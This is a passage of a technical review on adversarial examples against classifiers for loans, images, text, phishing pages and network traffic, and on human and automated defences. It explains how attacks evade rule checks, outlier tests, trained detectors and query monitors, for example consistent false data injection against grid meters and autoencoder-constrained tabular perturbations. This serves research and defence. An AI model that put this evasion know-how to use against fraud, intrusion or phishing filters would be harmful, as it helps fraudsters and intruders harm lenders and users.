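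Suppose a lender's model rejects an unemployed applicant because it expects a default. The applicant could get a different answer in several ways:

- The applicant finds a job. The new record is true and the risk has fallen, so the model may be right to approve the loan.
- The applicant invents a job. The risk is unchanged, and the false record has fooled the model.
- A friend signs over a car to the applicant and takes it back after the approval. The record is true when the lender checks it, but the risk is much the same as before.

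Dyrmishi and colleagues list preserving meaning among the practical considerations for an attack. On this view, an applicant who finds a job has changed the facts and so hasn't produced an adversarial example. Kireev and colleagues reject this requirement. They argue that if a change is feasible, affordable and gets attackers what they want, "the attack presents a valid threat", even if the true label has changed. They put the cost of temporary changes to official documents, such as those involving a borrowed car, at $100.

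For fraud and malware, the two views rarely conflict, because an altered example that still serves the attacker's purpose keeps its true label. A payment with a stolen card is fraudulent whichever device sends it, and a program that still steals passwords is still malware.

Lending is harder because the label describes the future, and the change may affect whether the borrower repays. Kireev and colleagues report that attacks on home-loan models earned an average profit of $400,000 to $600,000, counting the whole loan as the attacker's gain. That is reasonable if the borrower never repays, but a borrower who finds work and repays with interest gains far less, and the lender may lose nothing. The profit figures therefore make sense only if the borrower still defaults, which the definition of the attack doesn't require.

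A tester can avoid some of this difficulty by starting with changes that could hardly affect repayment. Kireev and colleagues put the cost of applying on a different weekday at $0.10. If that change alone turns a rejection into an approval, the model has made at least one mistake, because the day of the application doesn't affect how likely the borrower is to repay.

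## What people notice

A limit on the size of a perturbation works as a stealth requirement only if people overlook small changes and notice large ones. Researchers have tested this with photographs, short texts and web pages by mixing altered inputs with untouched ones and asking people to judge them. The answers about untouched inputs matter as much as those about altered ones, since someone who calls every input altered would catch every attack.

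### Why norms misjudge what people see

Shifting a picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. The L0 and L∞ norms of the change both reach their maximum, yet a viewer sees the same stripes. Erasing the tail of a letter Q changes only a few pixels but turns it into an O. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives similar examples from photographs: people hardly notice a slight rotation that produces a large norm, while removing a few important edges can change what they see even though the norm is small.

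In 2018, Sharif and colleagues ran an early behavioural study of how well norms match perception, but they tested only L0, L2 and L∞. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) tested small changes like those a human inspector would face. Based on the results, it cautions against pixel norms and several alternatives, including structural similarity (a standard measure of image quality) and distances computed inside a neural network. Of the 32 papers it surveyed, 27 used pixel norms in their attacks. About a fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that norms match perception, half used them because earlier papers had, and the rest gave no reason.

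*Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) collected people's ratings of adversarial images. It also found norms unsuitable, but described automated measures of image quality as a solid replacement.

### Pictures that were supposed to look real

Some attacks don't bound the norm of the change. They recolour parts of a photograph, or have a diffusion model redraw it, on the theory that people won't object to a wall in a different colour. Several of the papers proposing these attacks call the results imperceptible. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested six such attacks on 346 people, who gave 34,600 ratings.

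Participants first had to pass a colour-vision test and pick out the altered picture in at least five of six pairs. Each then rated 50 untouched photographs and 50 altered by a single attack, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Six more pictures served as attention checks. Each participant saw a random selection of pictures, so they might never see the original of an altered one.

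Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test, which suits this experiment better than an ordinary significance test because a small study can easily miss a difference that exists. The equivalence test starts from the assumption that the average ratings of real and altered pictures differ by more than a set margin, and an attack counts as imperceptible only if the data rule that out. The researchers set the margin at 0.2 points, based on how much the average rating of untouched photographs varied in simulated samples from their first three experiments.

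| Attack | What it does | Fools the model | Untouched pictures | Altered pictures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | Shifts hue and saturation | 14% | 0.9 | −1.1 | 2.0 |
| cAdv | Recolours regions | 31% | 0.9 | −1.7 | 2.6 |
| NCF | Recolours regions using realistic colours | 92% | 1.0 | −1.7 | 2.7 |
| DiffAttack | Alters the picture inside a diffusion model | 45% | 1.0 | −1.4 | 2.4 |
| AdvPP | Samples a variant close to the original | 8% | 0.6 | −0.5 | 1.1 |
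| ACA | Redraws the picture | 43% | 0.7 | −1.2 | 1.9 |

All six attacks failed, and even the smallest gap was more than five times the margin. AdvPP rarely fooled the model but came closest to passing with people, partly because it made them doubt the real photographs too. Its group rated the real photographs lower than other groups did and took about 23 minutes to complete the study, instead of 18 or 19.

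The model had undergone adversarial training, which made it harder to fool. The attacks therefore probably had to alter the pictures more heavily, and the sample pictures in the attacks' own papers do look less altered. The participants had also just practised spotting modifications. The experiment is strong evidence against the claim that these attacks are imperceptible in general, but it is not evidence about faint noise, which none of the six attacks relied on.

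Automated measures of image quality also agreed poorly with people's judgements, which counts against using them to replace norms. A combined score from eight such measures ranked the NCF attack first, although people found its images the easiest to recognise as altered. TOPIQ, the measure that agreed best with people, rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with their ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

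### How the task changes the rate

Faint noise is harder to spot. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, attacked models that answer questions about pictures and checked whether people could see the changes. Participants looked at 50 pictures, half altered, and labelled each "perturbed" or "clean". When the attack could change each pixel by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels, participants caught 42% of the altered pictures and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean ones. With a limit of 8 levels, they caught 27.4% and wrongly flagged 6.9%. The lower limit also reduced the attack's success rate against Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash from 94% to 69%.

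In a second task, ten people each saw 40 altered pictures, ten from each of four attacks, all with the 16-level limit. The researchers falsely told them that exactly half of the pictures were altered and asked them to pick those 20.

| Attack | L2 distance | Share that people picked |
|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 0.057 | 84% |
| SSA-CWA | 0.060 | 54% |
| M-Attack | 0.036 | 30% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 0.044 | 32% |

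People caught 42% of M-Attack-V2's pictures in the first task and picked 32% of them here. The lower rate doesn't mean the attack was harder to see, because people had to pick half of the pictures in this task. The four rates therefore average 50% however visible the attacks are, and M-Attack-V2 would have scored higher next to three subtler attacks. The table is more useful for testing whether norms predict what people notice. All four attacks had the same L∞ limit, yet people picked AnyAttack's pictures almost three times as often as M-Attack's. The L2 norm doesn't explain the order either, because SSA-CWA had a slightly larger distance than AnyAttack. With only ten participants, the exact percentages are uncertain.

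Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, report a much lower detection rate. Their attack changes only a patch covering 14% of the picture, placed where the texture hides the changes. They showed 20 pairs of pictures, each with an altered picture next to a clean one, to 28 people with a background in machine learning. Participants identified the altered picture in 4.2% of the pairs made with this attack, compared with 94.5% for a version of PGD confined to a patch.

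Participants could also answer that both pictures looked clean, which lowers the rate. Someone who sees no difference and says so scores 0%, but would be right half the time if they had to choose one picture. If participants saw the change in 4.2% of pairs and guessed in the rest, a forced choice would have given about 52%. The big difference between the two attacks remains, since participants judged both in the same way. But neither Dutta and Zhang nor Zhao and colleagues showed the same pictures to similar people and changed only the question, so it's unclear how much of the difference between 4.2% and 42% comes from the task rather than the attacks.

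### Small perturbations can sway people

People can also react to a perturbation without noticing it. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) found that people with limited time to look at a picture made more mistakes with adversarial pictures than with unaltered ones. As a control, the researchers flipped the perturbation upside down before adding it, which keeps its size and overall pattern but breaks its alignment with the picture.

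*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) began with a similar test, in which 38 people saw briefly flashed pictures and had to choose between the true class, such as "dog", and the class the perturbation was meant to suggest, such as "cat". The error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the flipped control. This was weak evidence, because the perturbation was large (up to 32 brightness levels) and may have covered up details that people needed.

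Three larger experiments, with between 389 and 396 participants each, avoided that problem. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like a cat, for example. In one experiment, the researchers took a photograph that showed neither a sheep nor a chair, pushed one version towards "sheep" and the other towards "chair", and asked which looked more like a sheep. Other photographs were paired with other categories. The largest change to any pixel was between 2 and 16 levels. Participants chose the version that the network favoured 3 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50% expected from someone insensitive to the perturbations, and the effect grew with the size of the perturbation.

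Later work weakened earlier evidence of this kind. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), people tried to guess which label a machine gave to an altered picture. In one experiment, the attack changed only 2% of the pixels, near the border, and 87% of participants guessed better than chance. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* re-examined such results and found that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied a lot between participants. People seemed to make educated guesses from features such as colour and from the short list of possible answers. When the researchers controlled for this, agreement fell almost to chance. This objection applies less to the side-by-side design because the two versions have the same subject and nearly the same colours.

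It is therefore too strong to say that only machines react to these perturbations. Strictly speaking, people who choose one version more than half of the time have told the two apart, even if they couldn't say how. But in practice the perturbation affects people far less than it affects the network. The network mistakes an elephant for a clock, while a person still sees an elephant and leans slightly towards "clock" only when asked which of two elephants looks more like a clock. Such a slight bias would hardly make an inspector more likely to stop an attack.

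### Reviews with substituted words

Text has no equivalent of faint noise, because a reader can see every word. Attackers often swap words for others of similar meaning until a text classifier changes its answer, hoping that readers will get the same message and suspect nothing. Of 15 papers that introduced attacks on text, 11 had tested this on six people or fewer, or on nobody. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) tested nine word-substitution attacks on 378 adults.

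The texts were film and business reviews of up to 50 words, which a model had to classify as positive or negative. Each participant read five altered reviews and five unaltered ones, one at a time and in random order, and never saw two versions of the same review in this part.

| | Altered reviews | Untouched reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Readers chose the correct label | 71.9% | 88.8% |
| Readers thought a computer had altered the text | 60.3% | 21.4% |
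| Average clarity, from 1 to 4 | 2.60 | 3.44 |

Readers mislabelled 28% of the altered reviews, but they also mislabelled 11% of the untouched ones, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points. The results varied widely by attack. With BAE and CLARE, readers chose the correct label only 55.4% of the time, little better than chance. Some of these two attacks' apparent successes are probably not model errors, because the new words had changed what the review said. With another attack, IGA, readers were right 87.5% of the time, almost as often as with untouched text.

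Readers suspected between 46.5% and 68.5% of the altered reviews, depending on the attack. Clarity seems to matter a great deal, as readers suspected 87% of the altered reviews they found least clear and only 26% of those they found clearest. They identified fewer than half of the substituted words in the reviews they suspected. When Dyrmishi and colleagues told readers how many words to look for in other reviews, the readers found 52%.

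The 60% may be higher than these attacks would produce in normal use. The researchers chose reviews evenly across perturbation sizes, up to 40% of the words, and suspicion rose with the number of substitutions. Two attacks never changed more than 20% of the words, which gave them an advantage in the comparison. The questionnaire also explained what "computer-altered" meant, so readers were looking for alterations. People who read reviews for their own purposes might notice fewer.

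The results on grammar may be reversed. According to the paper, readers suspected 44.6% of the altered texts in which they saw grammatical errors and 73.0% of those in which they saw none. But the questionnaire asked whether each text respected the rules of grammar, so a "yes" meant no errors. If the analysis counted "yes" as an error, errors increased suspicion. That would also explain why CLARE had the most errors when readers saw the altered text alone but the fewest new errors when they compared it with the original, while BERTAttack had the opposite pattern.

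### Phishing pages that get past the filter

A phishing page has to get past a filter and then convince a person. Draganovic and colleagues showed people 18 pages that evaded part of a commercial detector, but no ordinary phishing pages for comparison. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) added that comparison. The researchers recruited two groups of 235 people each in the United States and showed each person screenshots of 15 pages, each for a different well-known brand, which gave 7,050 answers.

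Both groups saw seven genuine pages. The first group also saw eight ordinary phishing pages, and the second saw eight adversarial ones. The researchers had altered four of the adversarial pages to get past their own detector, and the other four came from real phishers who had evaded a commercial one.

| Type of phishing page | Share that people recognised |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% |
| Adversarial, all types | 62% |
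| Altered by adding typos | 85% |
| Altered by adding images at the bottom, a visible password or a new background | 50–56% |
| From real phishers | 63% |

The second group wasn't simply more suspicious, since the two groups recognised genuine pages about equally well (86% and 88%). (A footnote in the paper gives the rating scale backwards. If the researchers had really scored the answers that way, people would have taken most genuine pages for phishing, so it's probably a slip.)

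One in eight adversarial pages had typos, and without those the 62% average would be about 59%. The three alterations that did not change the text made no statistically significant difference. Only 3 of the 89 comments that the researchers analysed for pages with a new background mentioned it, although it changes far more of the screen than a misspelt word. On the pages with typos, 69 of 93 comments mentioned them. A limit on the number of changed pixels might have ruled out the new background, even though it would have allowed the more noticeable typos.

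People recognised the real phishers' pages significantly more often than ordinary ones, but the changes made to evade the filter may not be the reason. The pages may have been crude to begin with, and nobody has the unaltered versions to compare.

An alteration that gets a page past the filter can thus cost the phisher victims. Suppose that a filter lets through 2% of ordinary phishing pages, about as many as Yuan and colleagues' own detector missed, and every altered page. A phisher sends links to 1,000 people:

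| Page | People who reach it | People who believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20 | about 10 |
| With typos | 1,000 | 150 |
| With one of the other three alterations | 1,000 | 440–500 |

Typos are still worth adding against this filter, but they leave the phisher with only about a third of the victims that a different alteration would. If a weaker filter let through 40% of ordinary pages, about 196 people would believe the ordinary page, and adding typos would be a mistake. All four alterations would look equally successful in an evaluation that counts only evasions.

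The participants knew they were looking for phishing, so people checking their email would probably recognise fewer pages of every type. People who visited a brand's website at least sometimes were slightly worse at judging its pages than people who rarely or never did, perhaps because they were overconfident.

### Whether a row looks plausible to an expert

People read a row of numbers differently from a photograph. A loan officer reads a form, perhaps with payslips attached. A fraud analyst may see a payment next to the customer's earlier ones, and a doctor may compare today's blood test with last week's. To these readers, a record is plausible if its values are consistent with each other and with whatever else they know about the case. A payment of $900 looks ordinary on its own but odd after two years of payments under $50.

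Researchers who attack tabular models have mostly replaced the expert's judgement with a formula. In their review of attacks on tables, Dyrmishi and colleagues describe several:

- *Feature importance.* Two studies had experts rate how important each feature is, then let the attack change unimportant features more than important ones. This assumes that experts check the important features most closely.
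- *Nearest neighbours.* Another study measured the distance from the altered record to the most similar record in the training data and treated a short distance as a sign of plausibility.
- *Familiar values.* Two related studies of phishing allowed a category only if it had already occurred in a phishing page.
- *Norms.* One study used the size of the perturbation, as in image research.

Each of these formulas can accept a record that an expert would question at once. A loan officer may care little about the number of open accounts, but will still notice 12 open accounts out of a total of 10. The loan application for $9,500 with an instalment of $332.14 is very close to a genuine one for $10,000, so it passes a nearest-neighbour test even though the instalment is wrong. The formulas can also reject honest people, since an applicant with an unusual career may have no near neighbours.

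None of the measures in the review uses human judges, so they don't show what fraud analysts, clinicians or credit officers would notice. Some researchers doubt that such a test is needed. Gressel and colleagues, whom the review cites, argue that people should judge the original object, such as the web page, and not the features computed from it. That is right for phishing and malware, where nobody reads the feature vector. But a loan officer reads many of the values the model uses, so the argument leaves open whether loan data needs a test with human judges.

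A test with credit officers could follow the design of the studies of images and text. Officers would review genuine and altered applications, with the documents they normally have, and the researchers would count how many of each kind they queried. False alarms would matter especially because attacks are rare. Suppose that officers did as well as the readers of reviews, querying 60% of altered applications and 21% of genuine ones, and that 1 application in 100 was altered. Of 10,000 applications, they would query 60 altered ones and 2,079 genuine ones. Fewer than 3% of their queries would concern an attack, so a lender might well decide to end the queries.

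## What automated checks notice

Software can check every application at little cost, which credit officers can't do. Automated checks use different information, so an altered record can pass one and fail another. A rule check needs only the record and a list of rules, while an outlier test needs earlier records for comparison. A trained detector needs examples of earlier attacks, and a query monitor needs a log of what each user has submitted.

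### Rule checks in a data pipeline

Many companies validate incoming data before it reaches the model. They check it against a schema, which lists the expected columns, their types and permitted values, and whether they may be blank. In 2019, Eric Breck and colleagues described such a system at Google. The software drafts a schema from existing data, and engineers correct it. The system then compares each new batch with the schema and alerts the engineers to any differences.

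A schema catches the cruder results of an attack borrowed from image research, such as a card that is 60% Visa or a protocol flag of 0.1. Dyrmishi and colleagues say that data quality tools easily detect both such values and broken relations between features. However, the tools can detect a broken relation only if somebody has written that relation down. A schema that describes one column at a time accepts a loan of $9,500 with an instalment of $332.14, even if the two contradict the stated rate and term.

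Engineers use validation systems mainly to find broken software, so many of the checks apply to whole batches. If the share of applications with no stated income jumps from 2% to 30% overnight, an online form has probably stopped working. One altered application hardly affects such figures. In a batch of 10,000, adding $30,000 to one person's income raises the average by $3. A validation system can therefore work as intended and still offer no protection against a single altered record, unless it also tests each record and blocks the ones that fail.

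Rejecting every record that fails a check can block genuine ones. The loosest mined rules for NSL-KDD rejected 1.7% of genuine test records, which would mean 17,000 blocked connections in every million with no attack under way. A correctly written arithmetic rule with a sensible tolerance should almost never reject a genuine record. A lender can therefore reasonably reject every application that breaks the annuity formula, but not every application with an unusual combination of values.

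### Changes that stay consistent

Checking a relation between several values gives little protection if the attacker can change all of them. Power grid operators, for example, estimate the state of the network from more meters than they need, and use the surplus readings to find faulty meters. In 2009, Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter showed that an attacker can alter the readings in ways this check can't detect.

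In the simplest version, two sensors measure the same quantity and both read 10. The operator estimates the quantity by averaging the readings. Each sensor's residual is its reading minus the estimate, and an alarm sounds if any residual is above 1 or below -1.

| Readings | Estimate | Residuals | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 10 | 0 and 0 | No |
| 14 and 10 | 12 | 2 and −2 | Yes |
| 14 and 14 | 14 | 0 and 0 | No |

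Altering both sensors shifts the estimate by 4 instead of 2, yet only the smaller error sets off the alarm.

Let x be the list of unknown quantities and z the list of sensor readings. A matrix H describes what the sensors should read for any x, so z = Hx apart from measurement noise. The operator chooses the estimate x̂ that brings Hx̂ as close as possible to z, and the residuals are z − Hx̂. The attacker adds a list of changes, a, to the readings.

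1. Suppose that a = Hc for some list of numbers c. The readings become z + Hc.
2. The best estimate is now x̂ + c, because H(x̂ + c) = Hx̂ + Hc, which has moved by exactly as much as the readings.
3. The new residuals are z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂, the same as before the attack.

If a has the form Hc, the residuals don't change, so no threshold can detect it. Otherwise, the part of a that doesn't correspond to any shift in x is added to the residuals, and it may or may not be large enough to trigger the alarm.

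For the two sensors, H is a column of two 1s, so Hc changes both readings by the same amount, c. The change (4, 4) has this form, with c = 4, but (4, 0) does not.

An attacker needs to know H and control the right meters, so an operator can prevent the attack by protecting some of those meters. If nobody can tamper with the first sensor, its change is 0, so c must be 0 and the attacker cannot make any undetectable change. In a larger grid, the operator has to protect enough meters to determine all the unknown quantities from those meters alone.

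Consistency checks on tables have the same limit, because they catch only changes that make fields contradict each other. A borrower who lowers the loan amount and enters the matching instalment passes the check, just as someone who alters both sensors does. The lender needs data the borrower cannot alter, such as an income figure that comes directly from the tax office.

### A score for unusual records

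An outlier test measures how far a record lies from the bulk of earlier ones. A common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how widely each feature varies and how the features vary together. With two features, the tester first expresses each value as a number of standard deviations above or below its average. If these numbers are u and v, and ρ is the correlation between the features, the squared distance is

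D² = (u² − 2ρuv + v²) / (1 − ρ²).

Suppose that a lender's past applicants had an average income of $60,000, with a standard deviation of $15,000. They asked for $15,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $5,000, and the correlation between income and amount was 0.8. Two new applicants each want $25,000 over 36 months at 1% a month:

| Income | Loan amount | u | v | D² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
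| $90,000 | $25,000 | 2 | 2 | 4.4 |
| $30,000 | $25,000 | −2 | 2 | 40.0 |

In both rows, each value is two standard deviations from its average. But high earners often ask for large loans and low earners rarely do. If both features follow bell-shaped distributions, 95% of genuine records have a D² below 5.99, so a test with that cutoff passes the first applicant and flags the second.

The second application is still valid. Its instalment is $830.36, as the annuity formula requires, and every value is within its range. The applicant may have falsified something or may simply want a large loan, and the score can't show which.

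A record can also pass the outlier test but fail the rule check. The $9,500 loan with an instalment of $332.14 does not satisfy the annuity formula at its stated rate of 1% a month. An outlier test on the amount and the instalment would not flag it, because a genuine loan of $9,500 at about 1.3% a month has the same instalment.

### Seven properties and who can measure them

Researchers who attack tables often call their results imperceptible without saying to whom. He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, split the idea into seven properties. Their definitions determine what a defender would need in order to check each one:

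| Property | What it requires | What a check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | A small perturbation, measured by a norm | The original record |
| Sparsity | Few changed features | The original record |
| Deviation | A small change relative to how the features vary together | The original record and earlier data |
| Sensitivity | Little change to features that normally vary little | The original record and earlier data |
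| Immutability | No change to fixed features | The original values of those features |
| Feasibility | Values within practical limits | Rules |
| Feature interdependency | Related features that still fit together | Rules or earlier data |

The sensitivity score divides each change by the feature's standard deviation. Adding 1 to a feature contributes 2 to the score if its standard deviation is 0.5, but 0.01 if its standard deviation is 100.

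He and colleagues measure deviation as the Mahalanobis distance from the altered record to its original, rather than to the average record. An attack that slightly changes an unusual record therefore gets a low deviation score, but an outlier test may still flag the result because it remains unusual.

The researchers ran five attacks on five datasets and found that the more effective attacks tended to be more perceptible. They measured the first four properties with formulas and judged the last three by looking at individual examples. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark for attacks on tables, scores the same four. All four compare the altered record with the original, so a good score means that an attack would be hard to notice for an observer who has both versions, but a lender's software normally has only one. The benchmark doesn't score feasibility or interdependency, the two properties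 that such software could check with rules alone.

### Attacks that stay within the data distribution

An attacker who expects an outlier test can try to keep altered records among the ordinary ones. He, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, do this with a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that learn to compress records and restore them. The first network turns a record into a short code of 8 or 16 numbers, and the second turns the code back into a record. Because the second network has learned from real data, most codes near a genuine one produce ordinary-looking records. The attack has three stages:

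1. Compress the original record into its code.
2. Change the code in small steps that push the classifier towards a wrong answer, restoring a record each time to test it. A penalty keeps the total change to the code small. The attack stops when a further step hardly alters the code, or after 300 steps.
3. Restore the final record from the altered code.

The researchers compared this with attacks that alter the features directly, on six datasets and three types of model. These results are for an ordinary neural network. An outlier here is a record whose code has a large Mahalanobis distance from the codes of the training data.

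| Dataset | Records | PGD: fools the model | PGD: outliers | Autoencoder: fools the model | Autoencoder: outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | 30,162 | 95.8% | 78.2% | 51.0% | 16.5% |
| Phishing pages | 11,430 | 96.8% | 100.0% | 98.0% | 17.8% |
| Pen-written digits | 10,992 | 85.4% | 0.5% | 90.8% | 5.5% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 89.5% | 21.3% | 9.4% | 0.0% |
| Electricity prices | 45,312 | 62.6% | 0.0% | 80.2% | 3.0% |
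| Forest cover | 581,012 | 95.0% | 100.0% | 88.7% | 36.1% |

On the phishing pages, the autoencoder attack fooled the model as often as PGD did and produced far fewer outliers. The advantage was also large for census incomes and forest cover. For digits and electricity prices, PGD produced hardly any outliers, which left little room for improvement. On the German credit data, the autoencoder attack almost always failed, probably because 1,000 records were too few to train on. The second network restored only 74% of the categories correctly there, so it was changing records even before the attack began.

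The comparison favours the new attack in two ways. PGD could move each feature by up to half of its range, and a smaller limit would probably have produced fewer outliers. The outlier test also uses the codes of the same autoencoder that generates the attack, so it isn't an independent check. A bank's own test might flag more of the new attack's records.

The test may also contain an error. He and colleagues use a cut-off meant for the squared distance, D², but their printed formula compares it with the distance itself. With codes of 8 or 16 numbers, a record could then lie about four or five times as far out as intended before the test flagged it. The figures of 0.0% are consistent with this error, since a correct test at this level flags about 5% of untouched records. If the software follows the printed formula, many of the true outlier rates are higher than those in the table.

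The researchers combine the two results by multiplying the success rate by the share of records that aren't outliers, which gives 42.6% for census incomes. This assumes that fooling the model and being an outlier are unrelated. Without that assumption, the share of records that fool the model and aren't outliers could be anywhere from 34.5% to 51.0%.

A record can resemble ordinary records and still be invalid. The autoencoder learns that instalments rise with loan amounts, but nothing forces it to apply the annuity formula exactly. It could restore a loan with an instalment $4 too high, which would pass an outlier test but fail a rule check with a tolerance of one cent. The attack also changes many features at once, on average 4.7 of the 12 in the census data. When the researchers added a penalty to reduce this, the success rate fell from 51% to 29%, but the average was still about 4.6.

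### Detectors trained on attacks

A defender who has examples of altered records can train a second classifier to recognise them. *Protecting network intrusion detection systems from evasion attacks* (Debicha, 2023) develops this approach for botnets. The attacker controls an infected computer inside a company and wants its traffic to pass as harmless. Debicha groups a flow's features by how much control the attacker has over them, much as Li did later. The *modifiable* features are the duration and the numbers of packets and bytes, the *dependent* ones (such as packets per second) follow from these, and the *unmodifiable* ones include the IP addresses.

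The attacker can delay packets, split them, or pad their contents. The attack algorithm moves the features that these actions modify towards their averages in harmless traffic, in steps that grow with each round. It tries 15 combinations of these features and recalculates the features that depend on them each time. The altered flow therefore passes any check that packets per second equals the number of packets divided by the duration.

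*Adv-Bot* (Debicha, Cochez and colleagues, 2023) presents both the attack and a defence. The defence leaves the intrusion detector unchanged and adds small neural networks, called sub-detectors, behind it. A sub-detector that receives only unmodifiable features gives the same output before and after the attack, but may have too little information to recognise a botnet. One that receives the modifiable and dependent features has more information, but the attacker can influence all of it. The thesis concludes that detection reduces the harm from attacks but makes the system more complex.

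A trained detector may learn traits specific to one attack instead of those that attacks share. Kumar and colleagues tested two existing detectors on network traffic altered by NetDiffuser, their diffusion-based attack. Artifact, which came from image research, measures how densely earlier data surround a record inside the neural network and how much the neural network's output varies when parts of it are randomly switched off. It then trains a simple classifier on the two measures. MANDA looks for records whose position among earlier data doesn't match the model's output, or that lie close to the model's decision boundary.

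The table gives each detector's AUC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen altered record as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unaltered one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Dataset | Artifact, plain FGSM | Artifact, NetDiffuser | MANDA, plain FGSM | MANDA, NetDiffuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| CICIDS2017 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
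| CICDDoS2019 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

Artifact's detection performance fell from nearly perfect to little better than guessing on two of the datasets. NetDiffuser doesn't use either detector when it computes its changes, so an attacker who had studied the detectors could probably evade them even more often.

Attacks that look natural do less damage to an unfiltered detector. On UNSW-NB15, plain FGSM cut the intrusion detector's accuracy from 89.1% to 16.4%, while the NetDiffuser version cut it only to 65.7%. After MANDA removed the records it flagged, accuracy rose to 62.2% under FGSM but fell to 46.8% under NetDiffuser, presumably because MANDA removed many records that the detector had classified correctly. MANDA also took 50 minutes to process 2,000 records on the researchers' workstation. At that speed, a million records would take more than 17 days.

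Detection has remained difficult in other recent tests. *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (2026) describes a defense for networks of connected household and industrial devices that combines evidence from several sources without changing the original intrusion detector. Even with this improvement, the detection rate stayed below 80% in most configurations.

### Monitors of repeated queries

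An attacker who improves a record by trial and error may submit hundreds of similar versions. A query monitor stores each user's recent submissions, measures how close each new one is to them, and raises an alarm if too many are near copies. It can detect the attack even if each record is valid and ordinary, because it compares the records with each other.

How much a monitor can add depends on how many queries outsiders may send. Grosse and colleagues asked this in their survey of practitioners and compared the answers with published black-box attacks, grouped by the smallest number of queries that each needed:

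| Queries | Practitioners who allow this many | Attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | – |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

The remaining 19.1% gave no answer. About 29% of participants allow at least 100 queries, and more than half of those set no limit. A monitor would help these participants most. A company that needs only a few queries per customer can set a low limit instead, which would stop most of these attacks without measuring similarity.

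Both defences depend on recognising that the queries come from one person. An attacker can spread them over many accounts or several weeks. Debicha's attacker doesn't need to query the company's detector. He trains substitute models on traffic captured from the infected computer, then sends only flows that fool those models. Similar submissions can also be innocent. A borrower may try ten loan amounts to see which instalment is affordable, and a computer that checks for new mail every minute produces almost identical flows all day.

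### Why good detectors are hard to build

Researchers have often tested detectors only against attackers who didn't know about them. Such a test shows whether a detector catches a particular attack, but not whether the attacker could adapt to evade it. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that attackers could get past ten published detection methods, and later researchers broke others in the same way.

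One might still expect detection to be easier than correct classification, since a detector only has to notice that something is wrong. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the advantage is limited. Suppose that a detector classifies an original input correctly and, for every altered version within a distance ε, either gives the correct class or rejects it. One can then build a classifier that never rejects anything and is correct for every altered version within ε/2:

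1. Run the detector on the altered input. If it gives a class, use that class.
2. If it rejects the input, search everything within ε/2 of it for an input that the detector accepts, and use the class of that one.

For example, suppose ε is 8 and the altered input is at a distance of 4 from the original. The search covers everything within 4 of the altered input. It always finds an input that the detector accepts, because the original is one and is in range. Any input it finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 from the original, and within that distance the detector accepts only inputs that it classifies correctly, so the search returns the correct class.

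The search needed to turn a detector into a classifier would take far too long to be practical. But researchers can still check whether a detection claim is plausible by comparing the classifier it implies with the best known results. Tramèr did this for 14 published image detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. One was reported to have 75% robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best real classifier reached 30%.

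Most of these detectors had never been tested against an attacker who adapted to them, and even adaptive tests could be too weak. In one test on handwritten digits, the attacker could change an image by more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest picture of a different digit. Such an attacker could replace one digit with another, so the detector's high score mostly reflects a poor attack.

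The theorem doesn't prove the claims false, since a detector could be a breakthrough that its makers overlooked. When a proof guarantees robust accuracy, the results for detectors and classifiers agree closely. One such detector had a robust accuracy of 37% for pixel changes of up to 8/255, and the best comparable classifier had 39% for changes of up to half that size.

The same argument works for tables with domain constraints, because the search can skip invalid records and the original is always valid. If distance means the number of changed features, a detector that is reliable against any two changes yields a classifier that is reliable against any one. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a robust classifier yields a detector for twice the distance, but that proof requires a point halfway between the original and the altered input, which may not exist in a table. For example, if a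 lender offers only 36-month and 60-month loans, no record lies halfway between the two.

All of this concerns the strongest possible attacker. A detector that such an attacker could evade may still stop people who use old tricks without testing them against it, and the evidence on phishing suggests that many attackers work this way.

### How many alarms are real

As with credit officers' queries, most of an accurate detector's alarms are false if attacks are rare. Suppose that 100 of a million records are altered. A detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

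- It flags 90 of the 100 altered records.
- It flags 1% of the 999,900 untouched records, which is 9,999.
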